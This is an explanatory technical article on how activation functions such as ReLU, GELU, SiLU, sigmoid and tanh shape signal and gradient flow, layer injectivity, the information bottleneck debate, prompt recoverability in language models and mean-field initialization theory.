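# How activation functions influence information flow and feature selection in neural networks

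## What does an activation function do to a signal?

In an artificial neural network, an activation function converts a neuron's summed input into its output. Nearly all such networks alternate linear steps, which multiply and add, with non-linear steps, which apply the activation function. The linear steps hold almost all the numbers that training adjusts. Designers usually fix the activation function before training, but it still affects which signals travel onward through the network and which weights training can change.

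A neuron here means one unit of a hidden layer, a layer between the network's input and output. It multiplies each number in its input x by a weight, then adds the products and a bias b to get the pre-activation, z = w·x + b. The activation function f turns z into the neuron's activation, f(z), which later neurons receive. All neurons in a layer share the same input. If each row of the matrix W holds one neuron's weights and b is now the vector of their biases, the layer computes f(Wx + b), with f applied to each entry separately.

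Transformers, the networks behind current language models, arrange such neurons in MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers, each consisting of a linear map, an activation function and a second linear map. These layers alternate with attention layers, which move information between positions in a text. Each attention or MLP layer adds its output to a running vector called the residual stream, so a signal that one MLP layer blocks can still reach later layers. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a vertical edge in an image patch or a word being French. It may be represented by a single neuron or by a direction across many neurons, which is a weighted combination of their activations.

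### Why linear layers are not enough

Without an activation function, the first layer of a two-layer network computes W₁x + b₁, and the second computes W₂(W₁x + b₁) + b₂. This expands to (W₂W₁)x + (W₂b₁ + b₂), which is a single linear layer with weights W₂W₁ and bias W₂b₁ + b₂. Any further layers combine in the same way. Tasou, Mpakos and colleagues (2025) point out in *Sparse Computations in Deep Learning Inference* that such a stack can do no more than basic linear regression. Two layers can even compute fewer functions than one. This happens when the middle layer is narrower than both the input and the output, because W₂W₁ then cannot equal every matrix of its size.

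The ReLU (rectified linear unit) outputs z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. This small non-linearity lets a network compute functions that no stack of linear layers can. For example, two ReLU neurons with weights 1 and −1 on a single input x have activations that add up to the V-shaped function |x|.

### Seven functions and their slopes

Training computes a gradient for each weight, which is how fast the network's error would change if the weight changed, and moves the weight in the direction that lowers the error. The calculation runs backward through the network and multiplies by the slope of the activation function at every neuron on the way, so the slope matters as much as the output. In the table, Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and leaky ReLU has a common slope of 0.01 for negative inputs.

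| Function | Formula | Output at −2 | Output at 0 | Output at 2 | Slope at −2 | Slope at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) | 0.119 | 0.5 | 0.881 | 0.105 | 0.105 |
| Tanh | (eᶻ − e⁻ᶻ)/(eᶻ + e⁻ᶻ) | −0.964 | 0 | 0.964 | 0.071 | 0.071 |
| ReLU | max(0, z) | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Leaky ReLU | z if z > 0, otherwise 0.01z | −0.02 | 0 | 2 | 0.01 | 1 |
| GELU | zΦ(z) | −0.046 | 0 | 1.954 | −0.085 | 1.085 |
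| SiLU | zσ(z) | −0.238 | 0 | 1.762 | −0.091 | 1.091 |
| Squared ReLU | max(0, z)² | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |

Sigmoid and tanh are S-shaped curves that flatten at both ends, which is called saturation. Their slopes peak at z = 0, at 0.25 for sigmoid and 1 for tanh. ReLU has a corner at zero, where its slope is undefined; the textbook chapter *Multilayer Perceptrons* follows the usual convention of setting it to 0. GELU and SiLU look like ReLU with a rounded corner, but both dip below zero for negative z. GELU reaches a minimum of about −0.17 near z = −0.75 and SiLU about −0.28 near z = −1.28, and both rise back toward zero as z becomes more negative. Squared ReLU is half a parabola, and its slope for positive z, 2z, grows without limit.

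The earliest artificial neurons, described by McCulloch and Pitts in 1943, switched from 0 to 1 at a threshold. This step function has zero slope on either side of the threshold, and gradient training needs a nonzero slope, so the smooth sigmoid replaced it. Adam Mickiewicz University's *Activation Functions and the Vanishing Gradient* dates sigmoid to 1986, tanh to about 1990 and the rise of ReLU to about 2011, a year after Nair and Hinton's paper on it. Leaky ReLU followed to fix ReLU neurons stuck at zero. Hendrycks and Gimpel introduced GELU in 2016. Elfwing, Uchibe and Doya introduced SiLU, and Ramachandran and colleagues found the same form by automated search in 2017 and named it Swish. *Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2026) notes that squared ReLU belongs to a family that mathematicians call truncated powers.

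Early transformers used ReLU or GELU in their MLP layers, and Tasou and colleagues name BERT and GPT among the models with GELU. Most language models in 2026 use SwiGLU, a gated unit built on SiLU; *Prox* (2026) lists Qwen3, Llama-3 and Mistral among them. One exception is NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), which uses squared ReLU in its MLP layers. Another is the language model Kimi K3, whose gate multiplies the two oldest smooth functions, sigmoid and tanh; *GC-MoE K3* (2026) gives the formula.

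### Three meanings of "gate"

Papers describe most of these functions as gates, but they use the word for both hard switches and soft weightings. ReLU is a hard switch that multiplies the pre-activation by 1 or 0. GELU and SiLU are soft weightings that multiply it by a fraction between 0 and 1, which rises with the pre-activation. SiLU passes 88% of a pre-activation of 2 and 12% of a pre-activation of −2. *Rethinking Neural Nonlinearity as Gating* (Sabih, Hannig and Teich, 2026) shows that a single sharpness setting τ connects the hard and soft versions. The function zσ(τz), where z is the pre-activation and σ is the sigmoid, is SiLU at τ = 1 and approaches ReLU as τ grows. At τ = 1.702 it is close to GELU. For z = 2, it outputs 1.936 and GELU outputs 1.954.

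In ReLU and SiLU, the same number sets the gate and passes through it. Recurrent networks such as the LSTM and the GRU, which process a sequence one step at a time and carry a memory between steps, use separate numbers for the gate and the signal. They pass a weighted sum through a sigmoid and multiply another signal, such as the old memory, by the result. A gate value of 0.9 keeps 90% of that signal. Such a gate can block a large signal and let a small positive one through whole, which neither ReLU nor SiLU can do. SwiGLU also multiplies two separately computed signals.

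*Mean Field Theory of Activation Functions in Deep Neural Networks* (Milletarí, Chotibut and Trevisanutto, 2019) models a neuron as a noisy channel that either transmits its pre-activation or does not. Sigmoid gives the probability that the channel is open, while SiLU gives the average signal that gets through. A layer of sigmoid neurons therefore passes on these probabilities but not the signal itself, which is why sigmoid works well as a gate and less well as an ordinary activation function.

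### The on/off pattern

The hard switch can be written as a matrix. For a ReLU layer without biases, the output is D(x)Wx, where D(x) is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each neuron whose pre-activation is positive and a 0 for every other neuron. With biases, the output is D(x)(Wx + b). *Deep Representation with ReLU Neural Networks* (2019) uses this form, including the 0 for a pre-activation of exactly zero. The ones and zeros for all the ReLU neurons in a network make up its on/off pattern for that input.

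Two layers of this kind compute D₂(x)W₂D₁(x)W₁x. Inputs with the same on/off pattern share the same D₁ and D₂, so for those inputs the product reduces to a single matrix, as it did for purely linear layers. The network is non-linear only because the pattern changes from one input to another. With m neurons there are at most 2ᵐ patterns. *The Geometry of ReLU Networks through the ReLU Transition Graph* (2025) describes how the inputs that share a pattern fill a convex polyhedron, a region with flat sides. Without biases, doubling the input doubles every pre-activation, so the pattern stays the same and the output doubles too.

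GELU has no such pattern, since its weighting is never exactly 0 or 1. Rossi (2026), in *A Structural Interpretation of GELU and Threshold-Transmission Activations*, nevertheless derives it from a hard switch. Suppose a neuron transmits z unchanged if z is at least some threshold T, and transmits 0 otherwise, where T is drawn at random from a standard normal distribution. The neuron transmits z with probability Φ(z), the chance that T is at most z, so its average output is zΦ(z), which is GELU. For z = 1, it transmits z 84% of the time and the average output is 0.84. For z = −1, it transmits z 16% of the time and the average is −0.16, which is why GELU dips below zero. If T is always 0, the result is ReLU. A logistic distribution for T gives SiLU, and a uniform distribution between −3 and 3 gives "hard swish", a function common in networks for mobile phones.

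Hendrycks and Gimpel had already described GELU as the average of a random decision to keep or drop a signal. Rossi's random threshold gives the same arithmetic and offers an explanation of why the chance of keeping a signal should rise with its size. This is an interpretation, since a real GELU neuron draws no threshold. A deep GELU network also does not compute the average of many randomly switched networks, because its later layers are non-linear. Rossi's experiments suggest that the spread of the threshold matters more than its exact distribution. In a small image classifier, a uniform threshold between about −1.25 and 1.25 gave 51.3% test accuracy against 50.9% for GELU, a difference within the variation between training runs. Widening the range to ±3 reduced accuracy to 48.3%. More than 99% of pre-activations then fell inside the range, so the gate was almost never fully open or fully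 shut.

### One example, forward and backward

An input x = (1, 2) feeds two ReLU neurons without biases. Neuron A has weights (2, −0.5), and neuron B has weights (1, −1). A's pre-activation is 2×1 − 0.5×2 = 1, and B's is 1 − 2 = −1. The activations are therefore 1 and 0, and the diagonal of D(x) is (1, 0). The network's output is y = 3A + 4B = 3, where A and B stand for the activations. If the correct answer is 5, the error ½(y − 5)² is 2.

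In the backward pass, the gradient of the error with respect to y is y − 5 = −2, so raising y would lower the error. Multiplying by the outgoing weights gives a gradient of −6 for A's activation and −8 for B's. Multiplying these by the slopes of ReLU, 1 for A and 0 for B, gives pre-activation gradients of −6 and 0. Multiplying by the inputs then gives the gradients for the incoming weights, (−6, −12) for A and (0, 0) for B. The gradient for B's outgoing weight is also 0, because it is −2 times B's activation of 0. This example therefore changes none of B's weights, even though raising B's activation would have reduced the error more than raising A's by the same small amount.

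In matrix terms, the forward pass multiplies by W and then by D(x), and the backward pass multiplies by D(x) and then by the transpose of W. Both passes use the same D(x), so the switch that blocks B's signal also blocks its gradient.

Leaky ReLU would multiply both B's signal and B's gradient by 0.01. GELU multiplies the signal and gradient by different factors. At a pre-activation of −1, it multiplies the signal by 0.159 and the gradient by −0.083, which weakens the gradient and reverses its sign.

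B is blocked only for inputs that turn it off. For x = (2, 1), B's pre-activation is 1, so B is on and training can update its weights. A neuron that is off for every input in the training data gets no gradient from any of them, which Tasou and colleagues describe as the "dying ReLU" problem. The vanishing-gradient problem is a separate one, caused by repeated multiplication by small slopes across many layers.

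### Destroyed, weakened or unused

People often say that ReLU throws away negative values. That could mean any of three things, and they call for different evidence.

A layer destroys information if two different inputs give identical outputs. In the example, x = (1, 2) and x = (2, 6) both produce activations of 1 and 0, so nothing computed from those activations can tell the inputs apart. B's zero still carries a little information, namely that the second component of x is at least as large as the first. Adding a third neuron with weights (−1, 1) would preserve the difference between the inputs, because its activation is 1 for the first and 4 for the second. Whether information is destroyed therefore depends on the whole layer, and a zero at one neuron is not enough to show it. In a transformer, the residual stream may also carry a copy of the information past the layer. Smooth functions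 can destroy information too, since a GELU neuron outputs about −0.046 at both −2 and −0.1.

An activation function can also leave a signal too weak to be useful. Sigmoid never gives the same output for two different inputs, but its outputs at 10 and 11 differ by only about 0.00003. Exact arithmetic could recover the difference between the inputs, but the 16-bit number formats common in language models round both outputs to 1, so the difference is lost.

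Finally, a signal can be intact and strong but unused. If A's outgoing weight were 0 instead of 3, A's activation would still vary with the input but would have no effect on y. Inspecting the activation function could not reveal this. The usual test is ablation, which replaces the activation with zero or its average to see what changes downstream. With an outgoing weight of 0, ablating A would leave y the same for every input. Setting B to zero also changes nothing at x = (1, 2), but only because B is already zero there. At x = (2, 1), it would lower y by 4.

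## How much information does a nonlinear layer discard?

We can determine exactly what information a ReLU layer discards. Suppose a layer receives two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and its two neurons output ReLU(x₁) and ReLU(x₂). The inputs (−1, −2) and (−3, −0.5) both produce (0, 0), as does every other input with two negative components, so these inputs can't be recovered from the output. A layer of four neurons with pre-activations x₁, −x₁, x₂ and −x₂ instead produces (0, 1, 0, 2) for (−1, −2) and (0, 3, 0, 0.5) for (−3, −0.5). The first activation minus the second equals x₁, and the third minus the fourth equals x₂. This layer loses no information, although at least half of its activations are zero for every input.

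A map is injective if it sends different inputs to different outputs, so that the input can in principle be recovered from the output. In *Globally Injective ReLU Networks*, Puthawala, Kothari and colleagues (2021) worked out exactly when a ReLU layer without biases is injective. A neuron with weight vector w that is on for input x outputs w·x, which gives one linear equation for x, while a neuron that is off gives only the inequality w·x ≤ 0. Recovering the n components of x takes n independent equations, so for every possible input, the weight vectors of the neurons that are on (counting those with a pre-activation of exactly zero) must span the input space. Otherwise, some direction is perpendicular to all of them, and the input can move slightly in that direction without changing any activation.

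It follows that an injective layer with n inputs needs at least 2n neurons. If no pre-activation is zero for a given input, flipping the input's sign switches every active neuron off and every inactive one on. The neurons active before the flip and those active after it therefore form two separate groups, and each group needs at least n neurons for its weights to span the input space. A layer with exactly 2n neurons is injective only when it consists of n neurons with independent weights, each paired with a neuron whose weights point in the opposite direction, as in the four-neuron example. Haider, Ehler and Balazs (2024) proved in *Injectivity of ReLU layers* that the minimum of 2n also holds for layers with biases.

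Random weights require more neurons, because the condition must hold even for the input that turns on the fewest neurons. For normally distributed weights, Puthawala and colleagues proved that as the layer grows, the probability of injectivity tends to 0 if the layer has at most 3.3 times as many neurons as inputs, and to 1 if it has at least 10.5 times as many. A later conjecture places the transition at a ratio of about 6.7, and simulations by Haider and colleagues with up to 30 inputs agree with it. MLP layers in transformers often have about four times as many neurons as inputs. If the conjecture is right, a wide ReLU layer with that ratio and random weights would almost certainly map some different inputs to the same output, though the residual stream would still carry a copy of those inputs.

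A layer has to separate only the inputs that reach it. If the two-neuron layer above came directly after another ReLU layer, all its inputs would be zero or positive, and it would pass them on unchanged. Puthawala and colleagues use a similar example to show that a whole network can be injective even if one of its layers, taken alone, is not.

### Testing a particular layer

Checking the condition directly means going through the layer's on/off patterns, which quickly become too numerous. Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024), in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks*, proved that deciding whether the condition holds is coNP-complete, even if each neuron has at most two nonzero weights. A pattern that violates the condition is quick to verify once found, but unless P = NP, no algorithm can decide the question for every layer in time polynomial in the layer's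 size. Their algorithm scales well with the number of neurons but not with the number of inputs. For d inputs it searches up to (d + 1)ᵈ cases, which is 9 for two inputs and about 26 billion for ten.

Practitioners usually normalize their data, so real inputs fall within a limited range. Haider and colleagues therefore ask how large the biases must be to make a layer injective within a bounded region, such as the ball of radius 1. Larger biases help because they keep more neurons on. Consider three neurons with two inputs and weight vectors (0, 1), (−0.866, −0.5) and (0.866, −0.5), which point to the corners of a triangle. No choice of biases makes this layer injective on the whole plane, because it has fewer than twice as many neurons as inputs. Inside the ball, a bias of 0.5 on every neuron is enough, because at least two pre-activations are then zero or above for every input. A bias of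 0.4 is too small, because the inputs (0.05, 0.99) and (−0.05, 0.99) both give (1.39, 0, 0). With a bias of 0.5, they give (1.49, 0, 0.05) and (1.49, 0.05, 0).

For larger layers, there are two ways to find sufficient biases. One is to sample many inputs from the region, find the n neurons that respond most strongly to each, and make the biases large enough to keep those neurons on. To cover the inputs between samples, this method adds a margin equal to the largest distance from any point in the region to its nearest sample. In high dimensions, the margin shrinks very slowly as samples are added. For N random points on a sphere in n dimensions, it falls roughly as (log N / N)^(1/n). With a million points, that expression is 0.02 for n = 3 but 0.89 for n = 100.

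*Convex Geometry of ReLU-Layers, Injectivity on the Ball and Local Reconstruction* (Haider, Ehler and Balazs, 2023) introduced the other method, a geometric one for inputs inside a ball. It scales the weight vectors to length 1 and joins their tips into a solid with flat faces. If the solid encloses the origin, every input points toward one of the faces, and the weight vectors at that face's corners span the space. The method calculates how large the biases must be to keep the corresponding neurons on. Its guarantee does not depend on sampling, but it can require larger biases than necessary, and finding all the faces becomes infeasible in high dimensions. Neither method is feasible for a language model's MLP layer, which has thousands of inputs.

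Testing whether a layer's activations determine its input takes much less computation for one input at a time, since it only requires checking whether the weight vectors of the active neurons span the input space. *Analysis of Invariance and Robustness via Invertibility of ReLU-Networks* (Behrmann, Dittmer and colleagues, 2018) applied this test to a network trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each. The network's first layer had 3,500 ReLU neurons. If an image activated at least 784 of them, the activations determined the image. If it activated fewer than 723, the set of inputs with the same activations was unbounded. Between these thresholds, the set was sometimes bounded, and the inputs in it then looked the same to the eye.

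In a more extreme example, Behrmann and colleagues also altered a picture of a 3 until it looked like a 6, and then like a 4, without changing any of the activations in a first layer of only 100 ReLU neurons. This was possible mainly because the layer was so small. With or without an activation function, 100 weighted sums are too few to determine an image of several hundred pixels.

### Squeezing inputs together

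Leaky ReLU and tanh, like sigmoid, map different pre-activations to different outputs. A layer of such neurons is injective whenever its weight vectors span the input space, so n neurons can be enough for an n-dimensional input. But leaky ReLU with a slope of 0.01 shrinks differences between negative pre-activations a hundredfold, so inverting it multiplies rounding errors in those outputs by a hundred. Behrmann and colleagues conclude that such functions only replace the problem of different inputs sharing an output with that of an unstable inverse.

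Tanh can shrink differences by an arbitrarily large factor. Its outputs for pre-activations of 0 and 1 differ by 0.762, but its outputs for 3 and 4 differ by only 0.004. Puthawala and colleagues proved that for an injective ReLU layer, the distance between two outputs is always at least some fixed fraction of the distance between the inputs. No such fraction exists for a tanh layer whose inputs can be arbitrarily large. A tanh layer can therefore be injective and still, at any realistic precision, preserve less information than a ReLU layer.

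The amount of information lost depends on how finely one measures the output. If an observer divides tanh's output range, from −1 to 1, into 30 equal bins and records only the bin, every pre-activation above about 1.68 lands in the top bin. The observer then cannot distinguish 3, 4 and 40. A study that used 30 bins started a long argument about whether neural networks learn by discarding information.

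### The information bottleneck dispute

The argument concerned mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. For an input X and a layer's activations T, both with a finite number of possible values, it is

I(X;T) = Σ p(x,t) log₂ [p(x,t) / (p(x)p(t))],

where the sum runs over all pairs of values. It also equals H(X) − H(X|T), the uncertainty about X in bits minus the uncertainty that remains after one observes T. If X is one of eight equally likely inputs, H(X) is 3 bits. A layer that gives eight different outputs has 3 bits of mutual information with the input. If the inputs merge into four pairs, it has 2 bits, and if all eight give the same output, it has none.

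Goldfeld and Polyanskiy (2020) explain in *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* that the mutual information between inputs and activations is almost uninformative for most ordinary networks. For almost any fixed weights, a tanh network turns 4,096 different inputs into 4,096 different activation vectors, even in narrow layers. If the inputs are equally likely, the mutual information is therefore log₂ 4096 = 12 bits before, during and after training. If the inputs vary continuously, it is infinite, because a real number has infinitely many digits and the layer preserves them in ever finer variations of its output. According to *Information Bottleneck* (Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen, 2021), it is also infinite for ReLU networks with continuous inputs, even though ReLU can merge some of the inputs.

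Tishby and Zaslavsky proposed in 2015 that each layer of a deep network acts as an "information bottleneck", which keeps what is relevant to the correct answer and discards the rest. In 2017, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby reported evidence from a small tanh network that sorted 4,096 strings of 12 bits into two classes. They calculated mutual information by placing each activation in one of 30 bins. Early in training, the layers' information about the correct class rose. During the much longer "compression phase" that followed, their information about the input fell. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby argued that this compression is why deep networks perform well on new data.

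Saxe and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2018 with ReLU in place of tanh. The network classified about as well, but its ReLU layers showed no compression. They attributed the compression in tanh networks to saturation, in which activations move toward −1 and 1 during training and pile up in the outermost bins. They also trained a tanh network on only 30% of the data. It showed compression but still did badly on new inputs, which counts against the idea that compression makes networks generalize. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby replied that Saxe and colleagues had estimated the mutual information incorrectly.

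The true mutual information between the input and each hidden layer of the tanh network was a constant 12 bits, so the rising and falling curves came from the binning. According to Goldfeld and Polyanskiy, with much narrower bins, of width 0.0001, the estimate stays close to 12 bits in every hidden layer for almost all of training. The curves from wider bins still reflect a real change in the network, because they fall when inputs of the same class move close together in a layer and more of them share a bin. On this account, the network was clustering its inputs, and the binning made that clustering look like a loss of information.

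Saxe and colleagues' ReLU measurements were also flawed, because they used one set of bins for the whole network, ranging from zero to the largest activation that any neuron reached during training. Chelombiev, Houghton and O'Donnell (2019), in *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks*, found that the largest activations differed by up to a factor of about 100 between layers and stages of training, so in some layers nearly all activations fell into the lowest bin. They instead chose new bin edges for each layer at each stage, so that every bin held the same number of distinct activation values, and trained 50 networks for each activation function. With these bins, the results for ReLU networks depended on their starting weights. Some compressed information, some did the opposite and some barely changed, and the average was flat. ELU, SiLU and a shifted softplus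 (a smooth relative of ReLU) showed compression on average, though less than tanh.

All three of those functions flatten out for large negative inputs but not for large positive ones, so Chelombiev and colleagues' result shows that compression does not require flattening at both ends. Their conclusion that it does not require saturation is a little too strong. A penalty on large weights made ReLU networks compress strongly, which suggests that compression depends on more than the activation function. Across networks, accuracy on new data correlated significantly with compression in the output layer but not in the hidden layers.

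Lorenzen and colleagues avoided the measurement problem by training quantized networks, which round every activation to one of a small number of levels on each forward pass. Because the rounding is part of the computation, mutual information is meaningful and can be calculated exactly. In the original task, tanh networks compressed only in the last hidden layer, and ReLU networks did not compress in any hidden layer. The output layer compressed in every experiment. The 2017 observation was therefore not purely an artifact of binning, but the critics were right that compression is not universal. In larger networks with many neurons per layer, even coarse rounding merged no inputs, so there was no compression to observe. This result matters most for modern models, because their layers are far wider than those in the original experiment, which had ten neurons or fewer.

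### Do language models lose any of the prompt?

Most current language models are decoder-only transformers, which read a prompt as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). Each position receives information only from itself and earlier positions, and the model predicts the next token from its state at the last position, a vector of perhaps a few thousand numbers. *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under its assumptions, different prompts almost surely give different last-token states, even when the prompts are long. "Almost surely" means with probability 1 over the random starting weights.

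The assumptions are as follows:

- The vocabulary and the maximum prompt length are finite.
- Every component is real-analytic, meaning that near each point it equals a convergent power series. GELU, SiLU, sigmoid and tanh all qualify.
- The starting weights come from a continuous distribution, such as a normal one.
- Training consists of a finite number of gradient descent steps, on the full data or in batches, with step sizes between 0 and 1.

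The proof takes two prompts and considers the squared distance between their last-token states as a function of the model's weights. This function is real-analytic, so it is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set with no volume. The first case is impossible because some weights can be constructed that give the two prompts different states. Random starting weights therefore have probability 0 of giving them the same state. There are only finitely many pairs of prompts, so the probability that any pair shares a state is also 0. A gradient step can reshape the distribution of possible weights, but it cannot collapse it onto a set with no volume.

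A single neuron with one weight w shows why the proof works for GELU but not for ReLU. For the inputs 1 and 2, its outputs are f(w) and f(2w). With GELU, these are equal only at w = 0 and near w = −0.51, and a random weight has zero probability of equaling either value. With ReLU, both outputs are 0 for every negative w, which is half of all possible weights. The proof does not apply to ReLU because its flat half and its corner at zero make it non-analytic. Transformers with ReLU may still map different prompts to different representations, since they have many neurons and a residual stream, but showing this requires a different argument.

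The theorem also does not contradict the ReLU results above, which concern whether a layer maps all distinct real vectors to different outputs. Prompts are a finite set of points in a continuous space, so two of them would have the same representation only by coincidence. GELU and SiLU neurons do give equal outputs for some pairs of pre-activations, but that is not enough to give two different prompts the same representation.

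Nikolaou and colleagues checked 18 well-known language models and found a real-analytic activation function in every one, but this leaves some gaps. Squared ReLU, which NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano uses, is not real-analytic. Several of the 18 models, including Mixtral and DeepSeek-V3, send each token to a few selected subnetworks, and that hard selection is not analytic either. Developers also usually train with variants of gradient descent such as Adam, and they run models with rounded numbers, which makes exact collisions possible.

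Experiments partly fill these gaps. The researchers compared the last-token states of 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web text and computer code, about 5 billion pairs for each model, and found no collisions. In Llama-3.1-8B the smallest distance was 0.001 in the first layer and 0.62 in the last, compared with a collision threshold of 0.000001. They then added every possible next token to each of the ten prompts with the closest states, which gave more than 343 billion pairs per model, and again found no collisions. Rounding the weights to 4 or 8 bits did not produce any either. The closest pairs they inspected were nearly identical pieces of code that differed only in blank lines at the end. A search can cover only a tiny fraction of possible prompts, since a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁰ prompts of 20 tokens, but the distances suggest that ordinary prompts are not close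 to colliding.

The same researchers built SIPIT, an algorithm that recovers the prompt from the model's weights and the states at every position in one layer. Because the state at the first position depends only on the first token, SIPIT tries candidate tokens until one reproduces that state. It then repeats this for each later position, with the tokens already found held fixed. It uses gradients to decide which tokens to try first. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, it recovered every token from GPT-2 Small in an average of 28 seconds, compared with more than an hour when guessing in random order. Recovering a prompt from the last-token state alone is possible in principle, but SIPIT does not do it, and the researchers leave an efficient method for future work.

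A model does not necessarily use all the information that can be recovered from its states. In another test, Nikolaou and colleagues took 10,000 random passages from Wikipedia and ended each with the same unfinished sentence about a quick brown fox and a lazy dog. The top prediction for the next token was always "dog", but the last-token states all differed, by at least 6.2 in the final layer of Llama-3.1-8B. Each passage could therefore be identified from its state, even though it did not change the top prediction. It may have changed the probabilities of other tokens, which this test did not measure.

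Injectivity also doesn't determine the form that information takes. Encryption is injective for a fixed key, yet an encrypted message is useless to a reader without the key. Similarly, a detail of the prompt could survive as a tiny variation spread across thousands of numbers. SIPIT could use that variation because it can rerun the whole model for every guess, but a later layer cannot do this because its weights are fixed.

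## How do activation functions affect gradients in deep networks?

A gradient reaches the early layers of a network only by passing back through every later layer, and each activation function on the way changes its size. Let δₗ be the gradient of the error with respect to the pre-activations of layer l. Backpropagation computes it from the layer above:

δₗ = Dₗ Wₗ₊₁ᵀ δₗ₊₁

Dₗ is a diagonal matrix that holds the slope of the activation function at each neuron of layer l. For ReLU, it is the matrix of ones and zeros from the on/off pattern. Repeating the step from the last layer, L, down to the first gives a long product:

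δ₁ = D₁W₂ᵀ D₂W₃ᵀ … D_L₋₁W_Lᵀ δ_L

Sigmoid's slope is at most 0.25, so ten sigmoid layers multiply the gradient by at most 0.25¹⁰, or about one millionth, not counting the weights. The product is that large only when every pre-activation is zero, and it is nearly 6,000 times smaller when they are all 2 or −2. Larger weights can compensate, but they also push pre-activations toward the flat ends of the curve.

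Tanh has a slope of 1 at zero, so gradients need not shrink there. At pre-activations of 1 or −1, however, its slope is 0.42, and the slopes of ten such layers together multiply the gradient by about 0.00017. ReLU has a slope of exactly 1 for every positive pre-activation, so only the weights change the gradient along a path of active neurons. A single inactive neuron makes the gradient along that path zero. If the weights are too large, the gradient explodes as depth increases.

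Sepp Hochreiter analyzed vanishing gradients in recurrent networks in a 1991 thesis, and Bengio and colleagues did so in 1993. In 2010, Glorot and Bengio proposed scaling the initial weights so that signals and gradients keep their average size from layer to layer.

### Signal size in wide random networks

Researchers use mean-field theory to calculate how weights and activation function slopes combine in wide networks with random weights. Poole and colleagues developed the approach in 2016, and *Deep Information Propagation* (Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues, 2016) extended it to gradients. Each weight has mean 0 and variance σ_w²/N, where N is the number of neurons per layer, and each bias has mean 0 and variance σ_b². Dividing by N keeps the pre-activations the same size in wide and narrow layers. Below, "weight variance" means σ_w².

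A pre-activation in a wide layer is a sum of many small independent terms, so it closely follows a normal distribution with mean 0. Its variance, q, measures the size of the signal. If Z is a standard normal variable and E is the average over Z, each layer's variance follows from the one before:

qₗ = σ_w² E[f(√qₗ₋₁ Z)²] + σ_b²

For tanh, q settles at a steady value q* within a few layers. A small change to the input then changes each activation by the slope times the change in its pre-activation, and the next weights mix these changes together. In each layer, the squared size of the change grows by the factor

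χ = σ_w² E[f′(√q* Z)²],

which is the weight variance times the mean squared slope. If all layers are equally wide, squared gradients grow by the same factor per layer on the way back.

When χ is below 1, the network is in the "ordered" phase, in which different inputs become more alike with depth and gradients vanish. When χ is above 1, it is in the "chaotic" phase, in which nearly identical inputs drift apart and gradients explode. The boundary, χ = 1, is called the edge of chaos. Over 100 layers, χ = 0.9 shrinks the squared gradient to about 0.00003 of its original value, and χ = 1.1 multiplies it by nearly 14,000. In the ordered phase, differences between inputs fade over a characteristic depth of −1/ln χ layers, which is 9.5 for χ = 0.9 and about 100 for χ = 0.99. Schoenholz and colleagues trained networks on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and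 found that the networks learned only if they were not much deeper than the characteristic depth.

Sigmoid's squared slope is at most 1/16, so any weight variance below 16 puts a sigmoid network in the ordered phase. For ReLU, the squared slope is 1 for positive pre-activations and 0 for negative ones. Half of all normally distributed pre-activations are positive, so its mean is ½ for every q. This gives χ = σ_w²/2, which equals 1 at the boundary, where σ_w² = 2. Without biases, this variance also preserves the signal, because E[f(√q Z)²] is q/2 for ReLU and so qₗ equals qₗ₋₁. Kaiming He and colleagues proposed this choice in 2015, and it is now known as He initialization. With a weight variance of 1 instead, squared gradients would halve at every layer, and 50 layers would shrink them by a factor of about 10¹⁵.

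### Can later layers still tell two inputs apart?

Preserving the size of signals and gradients is not enough, because two signals can keep their size while coming to point in the same direction. Burkholz and Dubatovka (2018), in *Initialization of ReLUs for Dynamical Isometry*, calculated how this happens in ReLU networks. Let c be the cosine similarity of two signals, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. In a wide ReLU layer with He initialization, their formula gives a new similarity of

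[√(1 − c²) + c(π − arccos c)] / π.

Two perpendicular inputs have a similarity of 0.32 after one layer, 0.74 after five, 0.87 after ten and about 0.99 after fifty. The inputs remain different, but the difference that reaches later layers keeps shrinking.

Smooth functions such as tanh also make inputs more alike on the boundary, but designers can control how quickly. In *Finite-width shift of the edge of chaos in deep neural networks* (Caesar, 2026), the difference ε = 1 − c falls after l layers to about ε/(1 + κεl), where κ depends on the curvature of the function and the size of the signal. For a tanh network with q* near 0.14, κ is about 0.02, so two inputs with a similarity of 0.5 reach only about 0.67 after fifty layers, compared with about 0.99 for ReLU. Smaller signals slow the process further because they stay near zero, where tanh is almost a straight line, but a nearly linear network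 also computes less. Designers can't slow ReLU this way, because rescaling its input only rescales its output. In Caesar's measurements, ReLU networks transmitted 1.3 to 4.6 times fewer bits about the similarity of two inputs to the last layer than tanh networks on their boundary.

### Dynamical isometry

Because χ is an average over directions, it can equal 1 even when a layer preserves length in none of them. For example, a layer that doubles the squared length along half of all directions and erases the rest has χ = 1. The singular values of the network's Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of its outputs with respect to its inputs, measure how much the network stretches or shrinks different directions. If they are all close to 1, the network has "dynamical isometry", meaning that every small change to the input, and every gradient passed back through the network, keeps roughly its original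 size.

A stack of linear layers has this property exactly if each weight matrix is orthogonal, meaning that it only rotates or reflects its input. Normally distributed weights stretch some directions more than others, and these differences build up with depth. In *Resurrecting the sigmoid in deep learning through dynamical isometry* (Pennington, Schoenholz and Ganguli, 2017), the question is what happens when an activation function follows each orthogonal matrix. The calculation uses ReLU and "hard tanh", which passes values between −1 and 1 unchanged and clips the rest. Let p be the fraction of neurons with slope 1. On the boundary, the squared singular values of L layers have mean 1 and variance

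L(1 − p)/p.

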